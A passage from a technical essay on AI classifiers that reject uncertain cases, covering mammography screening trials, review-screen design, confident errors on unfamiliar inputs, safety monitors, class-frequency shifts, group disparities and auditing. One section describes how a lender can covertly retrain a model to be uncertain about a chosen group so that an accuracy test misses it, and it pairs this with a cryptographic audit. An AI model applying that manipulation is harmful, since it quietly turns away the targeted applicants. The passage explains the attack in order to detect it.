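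The safety net alert appeared 2,233 times, always after a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. These counts don't depend on comparing the groups. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second reader might have caught some. Nobody yet knew how many cancers were among the 1,156 dismissed alerts.

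Much of the increase in detected cancers was in ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, because this early form may never become dangerous. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase compatible with chance.

#### Reading after a "normal" tag

PRAIM also offers some evidence on rubber-stamping. Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those without a tag and 99 seconds on those with a safety-net alert. But they still sent about 5% of the examinations tagged normal to a conference, the same share as in the control group, and found 20 cancers among them.

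The control group found 25 cancers among fewer such examinations, a rate of 0.23 per 1,000 compared with 0.13 in the AI group. The tag may have made readers less careful, but with only 45 cancers in total, the difference could also be due to chance, and the groups differed in other ways. Even if the tag caused the whole difference, that would be about 16 missed cancers in 155,000 examinations, far fewer than the safety net found.

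### A randomised trial in Sweden

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that avoided the problem of choice by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored below 10, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

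The developers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each score. A score of 10 therefore means that an examination is among the most suspicious tenth, but it does not directly give the probability of cancer. This ranking is enough for dividing up work. In the trial, the software could not clear a scan alone.

Radiologists could see the overall score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until radiologists turned them on, which they were told to do at the end of the reading. Radiologists were also told to recall women in the highest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

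The AI group had 338 detected cancers among 53,043 women, and the control group had 262 among 52,872. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. The false-positive rates were almost the same.

The extra cancers detected with AI could still have been harmless ones, while dangerous ones were missed. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports a final result of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls this a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.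 The result narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, but it didn't prove that interval cancers became rarer.

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The table compares the two studies, with the AI group's figure first.

| | PRAIM, Germany | MASAI, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
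| Women analysed | 461,818 | 105,915 |
| How examinations entered the AI group | Radiologists' choice | At random |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 and 5.7, adjusted | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 37.4 and 38.3, adjusted | 20.9 and 19.4 |
| Change in readings | None required by the design | 44.2% fewer |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | Not reported | 1.55 and 1.76 |

MASAI is the stronger evidence that risk scores can cut readings by almost half without an evident loss of safety. It can't separate the effect of allocating readers from that of the marks, because the AI group had both. It also involved only 16 radiologists and one make of mammography machine, so PRAIM's variety of sites is a useful complement.

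#### Clearing scans without a reader

Of these studies, a Spanish trial comes closest to a real reject option because the software decided some cases alone. According to the summary on cancer.fr, the trial included 31,301 women, and each examination went through two procedures. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the software cleared low-risk examinations without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second procedure reduced the workload by 63.6%.

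OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the two procedures together found 252 cancers. Double reading missed 54 of them and the AI procedure missed 24, including 11 in examinations that the software had cleared alone. If the software cleared about 63.6% of examinations, that is roughly one known miss per 1,800 cleared examinations. The true rate may be higher, because this count excludes any cancers that both procedures missed. The AI procedure found more cancers, but a clinic that adopts it must be willing to explain cases like those 11, which no radiologist had looked at under that procedure.

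### Designing the review screen

The studies mostly agree that the person should judge first and see the machine's opinion later, if at all. The Serengeti experiment gives the most direct evidence. PRAIM's safety net and MASAI's hidden marks show that this sequence is practical in busy clinics, though neither study compared it with showing everything at once. The inspection system's screen could work as follows.

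| Stage | Show | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| In the queue | The next photograph, in an order set by the system | Scores and tags that let operators choose easy cases |
| Before the operator answers | The photograph, a notice that the classifier withheld its decision, and all the classes in a fixed order | The classifier's guess, its score and any marked areas |
| After the operator answers | The marked area, if the classifier's guess differs | A request to agree with the classifier |
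| Once the true label is known | Whether the operator was right | Nothing |

The notice should say that the classifier withheld its decision and that this is not evidence for or against a defect. The clinicians' missed treatments show that this statement may not be enough. If a case has several parts, the screen should require an explicit answer for each and never fill in "no" by default.

An explanation such as "Scratched or cracked: dark line near the left edge" helps the operator find the problem, but it also reveals the two classes that the classifier favors. The screen should therefore show suggested classes and marked areas only after the operator has answered. It can report glare or blur immediately, because that reveals nothing about the answer and may lead the operator to take a new photograph.

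It is often better for a second person to settle a disagreement between a reviewer and the classifier. In the British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the ordinary readers could not see the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the AI indicated one, two or three senior readers reviewed the case and could see the areas the AI had marked.

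Suppose the inspection system's operators are right on 90% of the rejected photographs and its classifier on 78%, and their mistakes are independent. In about 83 of 300 photographs, one of them would be right and the other wrong. A second person who reviewed those 83 would see about 23 of the operators' 30 errors. In practice, the reviewer would see fewer of the errors, because people and models tend to fail on the same cases. The reviewer should see both answers without knowing which came from the machine.

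Before the system goes into service, the deployer should test the finished screen with its own operators, using rejected cases with known labels at the pace of a busy day. Once the system is in service, the deployer can mix a few such cases into the ordinary queue without identifying them. It can also check how often operators agree with the classifier, since they answer before seeing its guess. If the classifier is as accurate as in the test and operators make few mistakes, they should agree in about 78% of cases at most. If agreement approaches 100%, the operators may have found a way to see the classifier's answer first.

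## When high confidence is wrong, and how to notice

In the inspection test, 14 errors had scores of at least 0.9, so no operator would have seen them. Four of these scored at least 0.98. In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues consider such errors the most critical kind, because the rest of the system acts on them.

Some confident errors recur because a classifier regularly gets certain kinds of case wrong. Scholz and colleagues train a second network to recognize these cases. They run the trained classifier on labelled images it has not seen and mark those on which its log loss exceeds a limit. The second network learns to predict the mark from the image alone, so it can reject an image even if the classifier's score is high. On 10,000 small pictures of clothing, the classifier alone was right 88.0% of the time. When the second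 network screened the pictures first, the classifier decided 6,291 of them and got 96.7% of those right. But the second network can learn only the kinds of error that appear in its labelled images, so it offers little protection when the incoming cases change.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The glove on the conveyor was an unfamiliar input that received a high score. For many networks, the score can even rise as the input becomes stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

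Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, each raw output is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Multiplying all of an input's values by larger and larger numbers eventually moves the input into an outer region, where it stays. From then on, for almost every starting input, the gaps between the raw outputs grow linearly with the multiplier, and softmax gives the class with the largest raw output a confidence that approaches 1.

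Suppose a two-class network has raw outputs of 2d and d for an input at distance d from the training data. Its softmax confidence in the top class is 0.73 at a distance of 1, 0.95 at 3 and 0.99995 at 10. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between the outputs, but an input twice as far away restores it. Confidence still approaches 1 as distance grows, so no threshold below 1 rejects every such input.

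Confident errors are most likely with measurements that have no fixed range. If a pressure sensor starts reporting in pascals instead of bar, its readings become 100,000 times as large, and the classifier may become more confident as a result.

The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have limits. Hein and colleagues therefore took a network trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it with images from outside that collection. The last two columns of the table show how many of these outside images would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

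| Images | Average confidence | Share that passes | Share that passes after special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 78% | 12% |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.825 | 82% | 0% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 72% | 71% |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 67% | 68% |

A stricter threshold would reject more of the foreign images, but also more of the ordinary ones. The special training taught the network to give every class equal probability on noise images, including some altered to raise its confidence. This did not reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. It solved the problem for noise and most of the house numbers, but hardly changed the results for foreign photographs that look more like the training data. A new type of part on the production line is probably more like those photographs.

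Decision models, which choose from a supplied list of answers, have a similar problem when the right answer is missing from the list. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026), a simple program chose which group of answers to offer several models, and it left out the right answer in 6–7% of cases. In those cases, the systems based on generative language models were still 70–84% confident, compared with 42–51% for a classifier trained on the task.

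#### Novelty checks and combined monitors

The simplest novelty check compares each measurement with its usual range and would catch the pressure readings in pascals at once. For images, developers can use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

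Because novelty checks alone miss ordinary mistakes, some developers combine them with other signals. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPROUT, a monitor that calculates up to nine kinds of measure for each case, including the top softmax share, the range check, the autoencoder's error and agreement with other classifiers trained on the same data. A second model, built from decision trees, uses these measures to accept or reject the classifier's answer. The developers trained this second model on some data sets and tested it on others, so a deployer may be able to reuse it on a new task.

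In the best result, a simple classifier of network traffic was wrong on 22.63% of cases. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the classifier's answers and left no errors, so nearly every rejected answer was wrong. SPROUT reduced the errors of a network that classified photographs of food from 16.69% of all cases to 3.28%. SPROUT helped much less with flowers and facial expressions. It also left many errors when it monitored classifiers trained without labels on data from an industrial control system.

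Agreement with other classifiers contributed most to these decisions, accounting for about 87% of the second model's reliance on its inputs for labelled tables and 59% for images. The range check and the autoencoder together accounted for only 5% for the tables. A deployer may still need both, because Khokhar and colleagues tested on ordinary held-out cases, which probably contained few strange inputs. Other classifiers trained on the same parts might also classify the glove as cracked. The monitor made classification four to five times slower, which matters on a fast production line.

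Before the system goes into service, a deployer can test how it handles kinds of fault it wasn't trained on. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, an earlier paper from the same group, suggests leaving one kind of fault out of the training data and including it only in the test. For the inspection system, the developers could withhold all photographs of one type of crack from training, then count how many of them the finished system accepts as sound.

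### Changed class frequencies

A score can also become wrong even when every case looks familiar. Suppose a workshop calibrates a classifier on returned parts, half of which are cracked. Out of 1,000 cracked and 1,000 uncracked parts, 90 cracked and 10 uncracked ones get a score of 0.9 for "cracked". The score is calibrated, because 90 of the 100 parts with that score are cracked.

A year later, only a tenth of the returned parts are cracked, or 200 out of 2,000. If both kinds look the same as before, 18 of the 200 cracked parts and 18 of the 1,800 uncracked ones get a score of 0.9. A part with that score now has only a 0.5 probability of being cracked, even though the classifier and the photographs are no worse.

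The correction multiplies the probability of each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

new pₖ = pₖ × (new share of k / old share of k) / the sum of these products over all classes

For "cracked", the product is 0.9 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.18. For "not cracked", it is 0.1 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.18, so each class gets a corrected probability of 0.5. The same correction raises a score of 0.9 for "not cracked" to about 0.988. To be 90% sure that a part is cracked, the workshop would need an uncorrected score of 0.988 for "cracked".

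The selective risk may not show this. Most accepted answers are now "not cracked", and those are right more often than before, so the error rate across all accepted answers could fall while half of the crack warnings at this score are false. The clearest sign is a change in how often the classifier gives each answer. The deployer can count this without labels.

The deployer can also estimate the new frequencies without labels. A program takes the old frequencies as its first estimate, corrects every score to match that estimate, and averages the corrected scores to get a new one. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing. The method assumes that each class still looks the same, so it can fail if a new supplier's cracks look different from the old ones.

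#### Decision models under changed frequencies

Iqbal and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with Jev, two open decision models, the general models those two were built on, and classifiers trained on each task. They resampled the test cases from five public data sets to create many random mixtures of classes. Each system kept a threshold that had accepted 80% of cases before the mixture changed.

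The threshold still worked well on average. Jev's selective risk rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial news sentiment and from 3.1% to 3.9% on question types. But a deployer faces one particular change, not the average, and some changes raised risk much more. One mixture raised Jev's selective risk on hate speech by up to 22 percentage points, and another raised a general model's risk on financial news by up to 35 points. The researchers advise retesting thresholds on the cases the system actually receives.

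The correction without labels helped a little where calibration was poor. On hate speech, it reduced Jev's ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.271 to 0.254 under the changed frequencies. Recalibrating on labelled cases before correcting for frequencies reduced it to 0.071. Most of the error did not come from the changed frequencies. Even on the original mixture, Jev gave 45.5% of the hate speech cases a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 67.4% of those answers were right. Temperature scaling alone transferred poorly. In 31 of 35 comparisons, its ECE rose more under changed frequencies than the ECE of the raw scores did.

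The choice of old frequencies in the formula also matters. Jev had no training data for these tasks, so the researchers used its average probabilities on earlier cases as the old frequencies. This lowered Jev's ECE on financial news from 0.107 to 0.089, whereas using the true class frequencies raised it to 0.172. The formula assumes that the scores were calibrated before the change. If they were not, using the true frequencies can make calibration worse.

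### Unequal effects on groups

Rejecting uncertain cases can make a system more accurate overall while making it less accurate on some of the cases it still decides. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 parts in the inspection test come from supplier A and 100 from supplier B. The classifier has learned to treat fine parallel lines as scratches. Such lines usually are scratches on supplier A's parts, but supplier B's machines leave them on sound parts.

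| | Supplier A | Supplier B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy without rejection | 97.2% | 45% | 92% |
| Accepted at 0.9 | 680 | 20 | 700 |
| Errors among them | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Accuracy of accepted decisions | 99.7% | 40% | 98% |

The misleading lines lead the classifier to assign high confidence to its wrong answers about supplier B's parts. A threshold removes low-confidence answers first, and for these parts those include most of the correct ones.

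In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data. They used five data sets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. In one, a model looks for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to look for the tube instead. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

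Rejecting cases raised average accuracy on all five data sets, but it did not always raise the worst group's accuracy. When the task was to identify hair color in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system rejected more cases. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, which widened the gap between them.

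Jones and colleagues also prove when raising the confidence threshold helps or hurts a group. They give each answer's confidence a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. If a group's signed values have a symmetric distribution of a common type, such as a bell curve, raising the threshold increases the group's accuracy on accepted answers when its accuracy starts above 50% and decreases it when it starts below.

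The second network trained by Scholz and colleagues had a similar effect on classes of clothing. Overall accuracy rose, but the system accepted only 111 of 1,000 coats, and its accuracy on coats fell from 74% to 71%.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues tested group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups, and rejection then improved accuracy in every group, although small gaps remained on two data sets. The method requires a group label for each training case, which developers often don't have.

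A deployer who can't retrain the classifier should at least measure coverage and selective risk for each group. Calibrating each group separately helps if the scores still rank that group's cases properly. Supplier B's scores don't, so the best response is to review all of its parts. That adds only 20 reviews and removes 12 of the 14 accepted errors. When the groups consist of people, however, treating them differently may be unlawful, and being sent to review can be a disadvantage.

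### Deliberate misuse

A loan applicant whose case goes to review may have to wait or supply more documents, and may give up. A lender can therefore turn people away without refusing them, by making its model uncertain about them. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is easy to do.

They start with an accurate, calibrated model and train it further. For most applicants, the training is ordinary. For a chosen group, the model learns to spread its probabilities almost evenly, with a small advantage ε for the right answer. With C classes, the target probability of the right answer is

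ε + (1 − ε)/C

With two classes and ε = 0.2, the target probability is 0.6 for the right answer and 0.4 for the wrong one. A threshold of 0.9 then rejects nearly the whole group. An accuracy test shows nothing unusual, because the right answer still has the larger probability.

In one experiment, the chosen group was applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, which was 2.2% of the data. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% after. The expected calibration error (ECE) for all applicants rose from 0.009 to 0.029, which many testers would still consider good. The manipulation was easier to see among confidence scores near the target, where confidence and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points.

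In the proposed check, an auditor supplies labelled reference cases and the lender runs its model on them. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy must stay below a published limit in every range of scores. The lender also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, so the lender can't falsify the scores and the auditor learns nothing about the model except whether it passed.

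Checking 1,000 reference cases takes 7 minutes for the loan model (0.42 seconds per case) and almost four days for a large image network (up to 333 seconds per case). The check works only if the reference cases include enough people from the affected group, whom the auditor may not be able to identify in advance. Failing the check doesn't prove bad intent, since models can be poorly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating a failure as a reason to investigate.

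A lender could pass the check and still set a higher threshold for some applicants or review their cases slowly, because the proof covers only the model's scores. A regulator should also ask for each group's coverage, waiting times and final decisions. The manipulation can also show up in the review records. If reviewers confirm the model's answer in 94% of a group's rejected cases, but its average score in those cases was 0.6, the scores are far too low for that group.

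### Auditing accepted cases

Reviewers label the rejected cases as part of their work, but nobody labels the accepted ones. A deployer who looks only at the review records can therefore find scores that are too low, but not errors made with high confidence. People can find those errors by checking a random sample of accepted cases.

The inspection system accepts about 3,500 photographs in a five-day week. At a selective risk of 2%, it misclassifies about 70 of them, and an auditor who checks 200 of the accepted photographs can expect to find 4 errors. If the selective risk rises to 6%, the system misclassifies about 210, and the auditor can expect to find 12.

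Chance also affects these numbers, so the deployer needs to decide in advance how many errors will trigger an investigation.

| Errors found in 200 | Chance in a week if selective risk is 2% | If it is 3% | If it is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 2% | 15% | 85% |

An alarm set at 9 errors a week would give a false alarm about once a year and would have an 85% chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 6% in the first week. It would usually miss a rise to 3%. Adding up the errors over four weeks makes a small rise like this easier to catch. The auditor would then expect 16 errors in 800 cases at a 2% error rate and 24 at 3%. An alarm set at 25 would have about the same 2% chance of a false alarm, but would catch the rise to 3% about 45% of the time.

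At 30 seconds per photograph, the audit takes 100 minutes a week. A program should select the cases at random on acceptance, so the factory can set the parts aside before they leave. The auditor should label each part without seeing the classifier's answer, and a second expert should settle disagreements. Without the second expert, an auditor who mislabels 2% of parts would report about 4 false errors a week, as many as there are real ones.

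The audit record should include the supplier, the predicted class and anything else that could define a group. In the example with two suppliers, supplier B's parts make up 3% of the accepted cases but would account for more than 3 of the 4 errors found in an average week. A small group with fewer errors could go unnoticed in a sample of 200, so groups of special concern need their own extra samples.

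Some daily checks need no labels. The deployer can track coverage, the average score, the share of each predicted class and the number of novelty warnings, separately for each group. It can also run the same stored cases every week to detect changes the supplier hasn't announced. Some variation between runs is normal. When Iqbal and colleagues sent the same cases to Jev four times, it gave the same answer for 96–99.8% of them, but some probabilities differed by up to 0.29.

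#### Recalibrate, raise the threshold or stop

Twelve errors in 200 would make a true selective risk below about 3.5% unlikely, so the deployer should act without waiting to find the cause. Whether raising the threshold would help depends on the scores of the 12 errors. If 10 of them lie between 0.9 and 0.98, raising the threshold to 0.98 removes most of the errors but adds about 200 reviews per 1,000 photographs. If most of them lie above 0.98, raising the threshold removes more right answers than wrong ones and may increase the selective risk.

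| Finding | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Errors mostly just above the threshold | Scores have become somewhat too high | Raise the threshold, then recalibrate |
| Shares of the predicted classes have moved, but the parts look the same | Changed class frequencies | Recalibrate on recent labelled cases |
| Errors mostly in one group | A misleading clue or poor data for that group | Review the whole group, then retrain |
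| Errors at every score, or many novelty warnings | Unfamiliar inputs or a faulty camera | Stop accepting cases automatically |
| One group's rejected answers are nearly all right | Scores too low for that group, by accident or design | Recalibrate for the group and investigate |

Recalibration makes sense when the scores still rank cases well but their values have drifted. The new labelled cases must come from both sides of the threshold, because reviewed cases alone can't show how accurate high scores are. The deployer also has to weight the cases if it labels a larger share of one side than the other. If it has labels for all 1,500 of the week's rejected photographs but only 200 of the 3,500 accepted ones, each of those 200 must count 17.5 times as much as a rejected one.

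The deployer should stop automatic acceptance if it can't explain the confident errors, if a single such error could injure someone, or if reviewers can't handle the cases they would get under a safe threshold. Every part then goes to a person or waits. After a repair, the system needs to pass a test on fresh cases before it decides anything alone again.
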